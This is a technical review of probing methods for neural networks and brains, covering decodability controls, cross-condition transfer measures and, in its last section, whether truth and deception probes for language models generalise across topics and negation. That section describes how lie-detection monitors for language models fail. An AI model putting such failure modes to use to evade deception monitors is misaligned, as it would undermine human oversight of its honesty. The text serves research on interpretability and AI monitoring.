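# Can decoding across time and conditions show that neural network representations are shared or used?

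## What a decoder measures, and the difference between decodable, shared and used

A decoder, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a variable from the internal activity of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. The variable might be the part of speech of a word, the object in a photograph or the truth of a statement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the rise of the method in language research to between 2016 and 2019. Neuroscientists apply the same technique to brain recordings and call it multivariate pattern analysis. Researchers in both fields also train a decoder on one topic, moment, layer or stage of the network's training and test it on another. If the decoder still works, that does not by itself show that the two situations share a representation or that the network uses the information, though researchers often draw one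 of these conclusions.

### Activations

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, or vector, from the layer before it and produces a new one. The numbers are called activations, and each place in the list is called a unit. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of activations for each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. The last part of the network, the readout, turns activations into an output such as the next word.

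An activation vector comes from a particular layer and token position, such as layer 12 at the ninth token. It also comes from a particular stage of training, because the network's weights change as it learns. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The simplest experiment applies a decoder to activation vectors from one layer and token position at one checkpoint, over many inputs.

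### Training and testing a linear probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network. The method has changed little since. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, stores the activation vector h from the chosen layer, and fits a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) puts high probability on the correct label. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one.) Fitting the classifier does not change the network. For a variable with two values, the classifier compares a weighted sum of the units' activations with a threshold.

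A network layer may have thousands of units, and a probe with that many weights can fit the labels of a small dataset by chance. Researchers therefore fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on the rest. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual refinement, cross-validation, in which researchers use each part of the data in turn as the test set and average the scores.

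A decoder's score is meaningful only relative to chance level. With two equally frequent labels, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If 90% of the examples are negative, a decoder that always answers "no" reaches 90% without using any information from the representation. Many studies therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the decoder scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 for any mix of labels, and computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a classification threshold.

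Alain and Bengio's results also show that a probe's score measures how accessible information is to that kind of probe. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost continuously with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. Yet deeper layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. The error fell because the category became easier for a linear classifier to extract.

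### Three claims and their evidence

A variable is *decodable* if a stated kind of decoder predicts it from the activations above chance on held-out data. The evidence is the test score, together with the controls described below. The claim has to name the kind of decoder because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses, decodability comes in degrees. Extracting the same information may take very different amounts of data, or a more complex decoder. A failed probe is less conclusive than a successful one, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to find it.

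Two conditions have a *shared code* if the same pattern of activity carries the same variable in both. A condition is a setting of everything else in the data, such as the topic, the language or the task. Suppose a network represents positive sentiment with one unit for English text and a different unit for French text. A separate decoder trained and tested within each language would succeed, even though the languages have no shared code. To claim that a code is shared, researchers therefore need at least to train a decoder in one condition and test it in the other without refitting.

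Information about a variable is *used* if changing it inside the network changes the network's later computation or output in the way expected for that variable. The change has to match the expectation because crude damage almost anywhere in a network will change its output somehow. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also requires that, when researchers alter an internal state, behaviour should change in ways that fit the state's supposed content. For example, if some activity carries the grammatical number of a subject, switching it from singular to plural should make the verb plural. Showing that information is used therefore requires an intervention, in which researchers remove or replace the information.

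The same paper illustrates the gap between decodable and used information with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets, although a chemist could decode the type of ink from it.

Much confusion in the literature comes from the verb "represent", which can mean either that information is decodable or that it is used. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call information "represented" if it can be decoded, and ask separately whether later computation uses it. *Representation in large language models* reserves the word for information that plays a causal part in behaviour, and Ritchie and colleagues likewise require a functional role. A reader of the sentence "layer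 10 represents truth" has to find out which sense the writer intends.

Real systems also show a gap between what is decodable and what is used. In an experiment from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), described in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers trained language networks on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could learn to predict it from the activations. In the brain, Ritchie and colleagues note that decoders of visual motion from scans do better in the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, than in area MT+, where most cells encode its direction. How well a decoder performs is evidently a poor guide to where the system processes the information. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar result in a transformer that infers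 how expert its conversation partner is. This attribute is most decodable at layer 8, but changes there have no effect on the output, and changes begin to affect it only near layer 36.

### Controls for the probe

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, can only be judged high or low against a baseline. Chance level is often too lenient a baseline, and researchers have devised several stricter ones.

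One control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with a small network for handwritten digits. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers combine the inputs in many different ways across many units, and a linear probe can pick out the useful combinations. Researchers can therefore attribute to learning only the amount by which the trained network's score exceeds this baseline.

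Another control keeps the trained network and shuffles the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies it to small networks that track a hidden state along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd (the parity task) or the running product of reorderings of three objects. The researchers moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which breaks the link between labels and activations but preserves any pattern that depends only on position. The control probes scored 50% on parity and about 17.7% on the reorderings, slightly above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six states. With the correct labels, the probes reached almost 100% on parity and at least 93.8% on the reorderings. Shuffling measures the actual chance level and exposes leaks between training and test data. However, it cannot show how much of the original score came from the probe's ability to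 memorise, because the shuffled labels follow no rule that a probe could find in the activations, so even a very powerful probe fails on the test set.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control for that. They studied part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads sentences in both directions. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of the word in both the training and test data. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. The rule is arbitrary but consistent, so a probe can succeed by recognising the word and recalling its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

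| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The control suggests that training added something to ELMo's second layer, even though a probe's accuracy on real tags is barely higher there than on the untrained layers. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that still tags them correctly must rely less on a memorised word list and more on something that ELMo computed from context. For the same reason, Hewitt and Liang doubt that the first layer is the better source of parts of speech, despite its slightly higher accuracy.

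Selectivity relies on the assumption that the representation can't supply a control task's random labels, so any success on them comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tags, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would be the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and have no clear equivalent for whole sentences.

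Other researchers have adapted the random labels to control for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and defined selectivity as the probe's AUROC minus the control's. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models tested.

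### Why a more expressive probe gives weaker evidence

The two probes on ELMo's first layer, one linear and one with a hidden layer, differ in accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on real tags. On random tags, the probe with a hidden layer scores more than twenty points higher. Its extra capacity helped it memorise far more than it helped it tag words correctly, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy.

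If the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang note, including tasks that the network never solved. A probe of that size trained on the pixels of photographs is an image classifier. Its success would show only that the category can be computed from the pixels.

Belinkov reports a contrary position, that one should use the most complex probe available to estimate how much information the activations contain, because a weaker probe underestimates it. That is right for estimating the amount of information, but most researchers want to know what form the network has already put the information into. The linear probe is also not always best. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word of a sentence depends, the simplest kind reached 89.0% accuracy and one with two hidden layers reached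 93.9%. They concluded that the simple probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a compromise measure that counts both accuracy and the effort of extraction.

### A network of two units

Even a linear probe that passes every control leaves the question of use open, and a network small enough to work by hand makes this plain. Let z be a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network copies it into two units, each with its own independent noise of standard deviation 0.5:

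h1 = z + noise, h2 = z + noise.

The output is the sign of h1.

Take h1 first. Its sign is wrong only if the noise pushes it by more than 1 in the wrong direction, which is two standard deviations. That happens 2.3% of the time, so h1 decodes z with an accuracy of 97.7%. The network's output is the same sign and is right equally often. The AUROC of h1 is higher, 0.998, because a positive and a negative example lie 2 apart on average and the noise in their difference is only 0.71. (The two scores are not interchangeable, and a comparison between studies has to stick to one of them.)

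If the probe reads both units, the signal in the sum h1 + h2 doubles to 2, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 because the independent noises partly cancel. An error now requires noise of at least 2.83 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so accuracy rises to 99.8%. The best possible probe weights the units equally, computing the log-odds that z is +1 as 8h1 + 8h2, and is more accurate than the network at the network's own task.

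Yet the network never uses h2. Its readout weight is zero, so setting it to any value on any input leaves the output unchanged. Reversing the sign of h1 always reverses the output.

Units h1 and h2 have exactly the same statistical relation to z, so any procedure that uses only activations and labels must give the same result for both, apart from sampling error. This is true whether the procedure reports accuracy, AUROC or selectivity, so a better probe or a stricter control would not distinguish the two units.

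## Training a decoder in some conditions and testing it in others

The basic test for a shared code is to train a decoder in one condition and score it in another without refitting. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a measure they named cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) and applied it to recordings from monkeys and to small artificial networks.

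### How to compute CCGP

One of those networks has two hidden layers of 100 units each. It receives an image of a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 and has to output whether the digit is odd or even, and whether it is larger than 4. The eight digits are the conditions. Computing the CCGP of odd versus even in the last hidden layer takes six steps.

1. Choose the variable and label every condition. Here 1, 3, 5 and 7 are odd, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even.
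2. Hold out whole conditions, at least one with each label. For example, set aside every image of a 7 and every image of an 8.
3. Train a linear decoder on the activations for the other six digits.
4. Test it on the 7s and 8s, with its weights and threshold fixed.
5. Repeat for every choice of held-out conditions and average the scores. Holding out one odd and one even digit allows 4 × 4 = 16 choices.
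6. Compare the average with the scores expected if the conditions had no common code.

Ordinary cross-validation differs in the second step, where it splits the images at random. All eight digits then appear in both the training and the test data, so the decoder only has to generalise to new handwriting. This is a weak requirement because, in seven or more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide eight points in every possible way unless they lie in a special arrangement. A linear decoder can therefore learn almost any grouping of eight distinct patterns, including a meaningless one such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest.

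There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder on each grouping, and with ordinary cross-validation all 35 had an accuracy close to 100%. Only the two groupings that the network had learned to output, odd versus even and small versus large, had a CCGP reliably above chance.

The sixth step needs a null model in which each condition has its own distinct pattern, unrelated to the others. Shuffling the labels instead gives the chance level for decodability. Bernardi and colleagues simulated unrelated patterns by moving the cluster of activations for each condition to a random place, while preserving the total variance between conditions and much of the structure of the noise within each. CCGP in these random arrangements centres on 50%, but the scores vary widely because, with only eight conditions, some patterns line up by accident.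 The researchers called a variable "abstract", meaning that its code transfers, only if its CCGP lay outside this spread.

The decoder was not fitted to the held-out conditions, but the network has usually been trained on them. In this example, it had trained on thousands of 7s and 8s. A high CCGP shows that a readout fitted to some conditions would also work in others. It does not show whether the network itself can handle new conditions, because testing that requires inputs the network has never received.

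### Rotation, shift and noise

A simple calculation shows what we can and cannot learn from a transfer score. Suppose that in the training condition, the mean activations for a variable's two values are two standard deviations of the noise apart, and the noise is normally distributed and equal in all directions. A mean-difference decoder projects each activation vector onto the line through the two means and chooses a value based on which side of the midpoint the projection falls. Each mean is one standard deviation from the midpoint, so accuracy is Φ(1), or about 84%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

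Suppose the means stay equally far apart in the test condition, but the line between them turns by an angle θ. Only the part of their difference that lies along the decoder's direction affects its output, so accuracy becomes Φ(cos θ), which is 69% at 60 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees.

If the line keeps its direction but both class means move up by two standard deviations along it, one mean is now three standard deviations above the old threshold, and the decoder classifies 99.9% of that class correctly. The other mean is one standard deviation above the threshold, on the wrong side, so the decoder gets only 16% of that class right. Average accuracy is 58%, but the AUROC is still 0.92 because it depends on how the examples are ranked, not on the threshold.

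| Test condition | Accuracy without refitting | AUROC without refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as training | 84% | 0.92 | 84% |
| rotated by 60 degrees | 69% | 0.76 | 84% |
| rotated by 90 degrees | 50% | 0.50 | 84% |
| reversed (180 degrees) | 16% | 0.08 | 84% |
| parallel, midpoint shifted | 58% | 0.92 | 84% |
| parallel, noise doubled | 69% | 0.76 | 69% |

Rotating the code by 60 degrees and doubling the noise both lower transfer accuracy from 84% to 69%, although only the rotation changes the code's direction. Refitting the decoder in the test condition distinguishes the two cases, because accuracy returns to 84% after the rotation but stays at 69% with the added noise. Transfer accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the accuracy of a decoder trained and tested within the test condition.

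The shifted case shows why accuracy and AUROC can lead to opposite conclusions, as also happens when researchers apply truth probes to new topics. The more relevant score depends on how the network might read the variable. A later unit with a fixed threshold would make the same mistakes as the decoder, but a readout that compares two inputs from the same condition would avoid them because the shift cancels out.

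Transfer can also be above chance when the two codes are very different. If the difference between the class means in the test condition is at 60 degrees to the trained direction, only a quarter of its squared length lies along that direction. Even at 85 degrees, accuracy would be 53%, and 10,000 test examples would be more than enough to distinguish that from guessing. A significant result therefore shows that the two codes overlap somewhat, but not that they are the same.

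Ordinary cross-validation would not detect the right angle between the two conditions' directions. A mean-difference decoder trained on both conditions together points halfway between the two directions, 45 degrees from each, and scores Φ(cos 45°) = 76% in both conditions. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the two conditions share a code, even though a decoder trained in either condition is at chance in the other.

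### The parallelism score

Researchers can also measure the angle without training a decoder. With four conditions, such as two images that each appear in two contexts, they subtract image A's mean activation in the second context from its mean activation in the first. They do the same for image B, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors. A cosine of 1 means that changing the context moves the activity in the same direction for both images, and a cosine of 0 means that the two directions are at right angles.

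Bernardi and colleagues extended this to eight conditions. They pair each condition on one side of a grouping, aᵢ, with a condition on the other side, bᵢ. If f(c) is the mean activity in condition c, each pair gives a vector of length one:

vᵢ = (f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)) / |f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)|.

Four pairs of conditions give four vectors with six angles between them, and the researchers average the cosines of those angles. The conditions can be paired in 24 ways, and the *parallelism score* is the highest of the 24 averages. Using the highest average means the researchers don't have to decide in advance which conditions correspond. It also inflates the score for random data, so they have to compare the score with those from shuffled data that went through the same procedure.

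A high parallelism score usually accompanies high CCGP but does not guarantee it. Suppose four conditions combine two contexts with the presence or absence of a reward, and their means form a parallelogram. Changing the context then moves the mean activity in the same direction with and without a reward, so the score is 1. But if the corners are not right angles, removing the reward also moves the activity along the context direction, so a context decoder trained on rewarded trials has its threshold in the wrong place for unrewarded ones, as in the shifted row of the table. Transfer can also fail because the means in the held-out conditions are too close together, or because elongated noise tilts the trained decoder away from the line between the means. The score detects neither problem because it does not depend on the length of the difference vectors or the shape of the noise.

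### A hidden context in the monkey brain

In the monkey experiment, the researchers applied these measures to a variable that the animals had to infer. Two monkeys held down a button and looked at one of four familiar abstract images. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. For two of the images, a correct response earned a liquid reward. For the others, it earned no reward but avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning, and the reward changed for two of the images. Each set of rules is a context. In the analysed trials, nothing on the screen indicated which context was in force.

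The monkeys' behaviour suggests that they kept track of the context. A monkey's first response after a switch was usually wrong, but once it had seen one image under the new rules, it performed better than chance on the other three, even the first time each appeared.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They recorded only a few neurons at a time, so they combined neurons from different sessions into artificial populations. This loses most of the noise correlations between neurons. The conditions were the eight combinations of context, reward and action, which again allow 35 balanced groupings.

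The first analysis used activity from a 900-millisecond window that ended before the brain areas could respond to the next image. This activity carried information about the previous trial. Decoders with ordinary cross-validation could read most of the 35 groupings in all three areas, but few of the groupings had a CCGP above the null. Context and reward had a CCGP above the null in every area. Action did too in the two frontal areas, but not in the hippocampus, although it was decodable there.

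The two measures differ most clearly for context in the frontal areas. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate and CCGP was about 80%. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, ordinary decoding was again about 90% accurate, but CCGP was at chance. The researchers suggest that the neurons mix context with image identity at that stage because the correct response depends on the combination. They say they would need more neurons to test this explanation.

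They also compared correct trials with error trials. On error trials, the CCGP of context fell significantly, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but none of these drops was statistically significant. In the frontal areas, the drops in the two measures are almost equal in size, and the estimates for ordinary decoding are about three times as variable, although the paper presents the results as a contrast between the measures. The data link CCGP to performance, but they are poor evidence that CCGP follows performance more closely than decodability does.

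Another analysis shows that codes can transfer between conditions without being exactly parallel. If context, reward and action each had exactly one direction, the same in all conditions, the eight mean activity patterns would form the corners of a box. The researchers generated artificial data from such boxes, adjusting the lengths of the sides until the CCGP of the three variables matched the recordings. Decoding accuracy, averaged over all 35 ways of dividing the eight conditions into two equal groups, was 0.70 to 0.75 in the recordings before the image appeared, and significantly lower in every artificial dataset. A linear decoder cannot separate some of these groupings when the patterns form a box, so the recorded patterns must have been distorted enough to make more of them separable.

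### Training that produces transferable codes

In the digit network, only the variables it had learned to output transferred. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, investigated how training has this effect. They began with five continuous variables and used a preliminary network to scramble them into a code in which only about 4% of the units were active for any input. The same network also had to reconstruct the variables from the code, so that the scrambling would preserve the information. A linear classifier trained on one half of the variables' range did well in that half, but its performance collapsed in the other.

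Transfer fails in this case even though the information is present and follows a consistent rule. The rule is nonlinear, so a flat boundary fitted in one region has the wrong orientation in the next. Failed linear transfer therefore cannot show that two conditions have nothing in common.

Johnston and Fusi then trained a second network on the scrambled code to perform several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a randomly placed flat boundary. After training, they gave a linear classifier a new task of the same type, trained it on half of the space and tested it on the other half. With one training task, the network's activations had collapsed onto a single dimension, leaving little that could transfer to the untrained half. With eight tasks, accuracy there exceeded 90%. In a stricter test, a linear regression had to predict the exact value of a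 variable in the untrained half, and it reached an r² of 0.8 when the network had been trained on nine tasks.

The proposed explanation depends on how many independent directions the outputs require. The network computes every output as a weighted sum of the same layer of activations. For P tasks on five variables, the correct answers vary along roughly P or five dimensions, whichever is smaller. Once there are more tasks than variables, training strengthens a five-dimensional component of the activity that serves all the tasks and follows the original variables.

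This works only if the tasks are related. In another version, the researchers divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no". The answers to one such task are nearly uncorrelated with the answers to another, so no small set of directions is enough for all of them, and the trained network did not recover the original variables. When they trained a network on 15 tasks with flat boundaries and more than 45 grid tasks, the code still transferred, with only a moderate loss. High CCGP in a trained network therefore reflects the tasks it was trained on as well as the structure of the inputs.

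Testing a decoder in new conditions measures whether the decoder generalises. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022), Ito, Klinger and colleagues asked whether the network's own performance on new combinations of rules improves as its representations become more parallel. Their task combines a logical rule, such as "both", with a sensory rule, such as "red", and a motor rule, such as "left index finger". Four rules of each type give 64 combinations. For every two rules of one type, they took the 16 pairs of combinations that differ only in which of the two rules they contain, computed a difference vector for each pair, and averaged the cosines between the vectors. This extends the parallelism score to variables with more than two values.

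They pretrained networks with two hidden layers on simpler exercises that used one or two rules at a time, then tested them on the full three-rule task without further training.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the full task (chance 25%) |
|---|---|
| none | 23% |
| one-rule exercises | 32% |
| two-rule exercises | 71% |
| both | 92% |

All the pretrained networks had higher parallelism scores than the network without pretraining. During pretraining on both sets of exercises, the score and the accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel codes directly helped the networks generalise. The correlation does not establish this, because any two quantities that increase during training will be correlated. The comparison between networks also suggests that the relation is not simple, since adding the one-rule exercises to the two-rule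 exercises raised accuracy from 71% to 92% with no significant increase in parallelism. To show that the parallel code contributes to performance, the researchers would have had to change the code and measure the effect.

The same paper reports parallelism scores from brain scans of people doing the task. In the regions where the score was significantly above chance, it averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. A cosine of 0.29 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Noise in the scans pushes measured cosines towards zero, so the true directions may be closer to parallel. But significant scores this small again support only partial overlap.

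### A formula for the readout's error

CCGP and the parallelism score are both summaries of a geometry, and neither follows from a general theory of how well a linear readout will do. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived such a theory for a particular setting. Each input has a set of underlying variables, such as the size and position of an object. A task divides the space of these variables in two with a flat boundary, and a mean-difference decoder learns the task from p examples of the network's activity. Averaged over randomly chosen tasks, the probability of error on a new example is

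E = (1/π) arctan √( π / (2 p c² D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 ).

Apart from p, the formula contains four properties of the activity:

- c is the overall correlation between single units and the underlying variables. It is the sum of the squared covariances between units and variables, divided by the total variance of the units times the total variance of the variables.
- D is the effective number of dimensions of the activity. If the variance along the i-th principal axis is λᵢ, then D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². Activity spread equally over ten directions has D = 10, and activity dominated by one direction has D close to 1.
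- f measures how well the code separates the variables from one another. For independent variables with equal variance, it reaches its maximum of 1 when they lie along uncorrelated directions and take up equal amounts of variance.
- s measures how well the code separates the variables from noise. It grows without limit as the noise along the coding directions shrinks.

The error falls as any of the four increases. With unlimited examples, the term containing c and D vanishes, so the error depends only on f and s. If both equal 1, the expression under the root is 1 and the error is 25%. If overlap between the variables lowers f to 0.5, the error rises to 30%. With very few examples, the expression under the root is large and the error approaches 50%.

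The derivation assumes that activity is Gaussian, but Wakhloo and colleagues found that the formula also worked well when it was not. For a network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, the predictions were slightly biased but explained 98.8% of the variance in the measured error. The formula also predicted the error of readouts from two macaque visual areas, and from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of rats learning a maze.

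In a small trained network, each nonlinear step increased the number of dimensions and reduced the correlation with the variables, while the following linear step did the reverse. The decoding error hardly changed between most of these steps. Two layers can therefore support equally accurate decoders even when their geometries clearly differ, so equal scores are not evidence that the layers share a code.

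*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes the theory as an account of how well knowledge transfers to new tasks. This is correct in the sense that the representation stays the same across tasks, but the decoder learns each new task from its own labelled examples and is tested on examples with the same distribution. CCGP applies one fixed decoder to conditions with a different distribution. The formula has no term for a shift of the midpoint between training and test, so it could not predict the 58% in the earlier calculation. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test data with different statistics to later work.

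### When transfer works better in one direction

Two conditions give two transfer scores, one for each direction, and these can differ. CCGP hides the difference because it averages over all choices of training conditions. The scores can differ because the code or the noise differs between conditions.

Suppose condition A is the training condition from the earlier calculation, with 84% accuracy. Condition B contains the same difference between the class means, plus a second difference of equal size at right angles to it. A decoder trained on B gives both components equal weight. In A the second component contains only noise, so the decoder's accuracy there falls to 76%. A decoder trained on A ignores the second component and scores 84% in both conditions. Now suppose instead that B has the same code as A but twice the noise. With enough training data, decoders trained in A and in B are identical,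 and their scores depend only on the test condition.

| Training → test | Extra component in B | Noise doubled in B |
|---|---|---|
| A → A | 84% | 84% |
| A → B | 84% | 69% |
| B → B | 92% | 69% |
| B → A | 76% | 84% |

Comparing the transferred decoder with one trained in the test condition separates the two cases, which the asymmetry alone does not. The transferred decoder does just as well if only the noise differs, but worse if the code differs.

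Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026), in *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech*, report an asymmetry in recordings from 110 electrodes in one person's brain. The participant spoke 100 sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them. For each condition, the researchers trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the sound of the sentence, then tested it in all three. For every combination of training and test conditions, the reconstructions correlated with the true sound better than a null model with mismatched sentences.

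The decoder trained on mouthed speech did equally well on mouthed and spoken sentences, and worse on imagined ones. Maghsoudi and colleagues explain this by treating the activity in each condition as a sum of components. Imagined speech involves only planning activity, mouthed speech adds activity that controls the mouth, and spoken speech adds the sound of the speaker's own voice. A decoder trained on mouthed speech relies partly on the mouth component, which is missing in imagined speech, whereas a decoder trained on imagined speech relies on planning activity, which all three conditions share.

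A second test measured how well the reconstructions identified the correct sentence, on a scale where 0 is chance. The decoder trained on mouthed speech scored 0.13 on mouthed sentences but −0.01 on imagined ones, while the decoder trained on imagined speech scored 0.07 on imagined sentences and 0.08 on mouthed ones. So although the transfer from mouthed to imagined speech was significant by correlation, those reconstructions carried no detectable information about which sentence was imagined.

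Extra noise in the imagined condition could also plausibly explain this result, because the decoders had to match a recording of the spoken sentence and imagined speech has no external cue to keep it in time with that recording. But if noise were the only cause, the decoder trained on mouthed speech would do as well on imagined sentences as the decoder trained on imagined speech. It scored −0.01, while the decoder trained on imagined speech scored 0.07. That gap favours a difference in the code, though it is small and comes from a single participant.

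## Whether probes for truth and deception transfer across topics and formats

Researchers have to train a lie detector for language models on statements whose truth they know or on lies they provoked, but they want to apply it to replies they cannot check. It is therefore useful only if it transfers. A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, and a deception probe learns to separate honest replies from dishonest ones. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether either kind of probe finds a representation that generalizes beyond its training data.

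### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated simple statements from templates, with one topic per dataset. Some place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word, and others compare two numbers. They added opposite statements by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They trained linear probes on the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement, because replacing the activations there changed the model's answer about whether a statement was true.

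In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The two datasets differ in topic and sentence structure, so the transfer can't be explained by a shared topic or structure.

The probes might still have detected how probable the text was. In the largest model, truth and probability correlate at 0.95 across the Spanish statements. For the negated statements, the correlation is −0.89, because the model still gives the matching word a high probability after "not". Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. It was accurate on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and probability correlate negatively. Probability alone therefore does not explain the truth probes' success.

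These accuracies depend on subtracting each dataset's own mean from its activations. This helps the probes by removing any shift of the midpoint between conditions, such as the one that cut accuracy from 84% to 58% in the earlier calculation. Someone checking a single reply could not do this, because they would have no balanced dataset from which to compute the mean.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions the probes found. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, and the model had to label a third, about a Spanish word. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and an effect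 of 1 means it labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it did false ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
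| cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Mean-difference and logistic-regression truth probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. But in the 13B model, the mean-difference direction from the cities data had about six times the effect of the logistic-regression direction in making the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark attribute this gap to the fact that logistic regression is fitted to separate the classes as well as possible. In their account, if another feature overlaps with truth, the fitted direction tilts to avoid interference from that feature, which improves classification but moves the probe away from the direction that encodes truth. In the 70B model, however,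 the two directions from the cities data had similar effects.

The last row of the table complicates the causal claim. A direction learned from text with no truth value substantially changed the 13B model's verdicts, even though the probe classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability may explain this. If so, intervening on these statements cannot separate the effect of truth from that of probability, but the same intervention on the negated Spanish statements could have.

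### Why negation can reverse a probe's answers

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested an earlier method that uses small neural networks as probes. They trained the probes on a LLaMA model's activations for affirmative statements about several topics and held out scientific facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

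Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the activations contain two truth directions. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

a = μ + τ g + τ p q,

where μ is the mean for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

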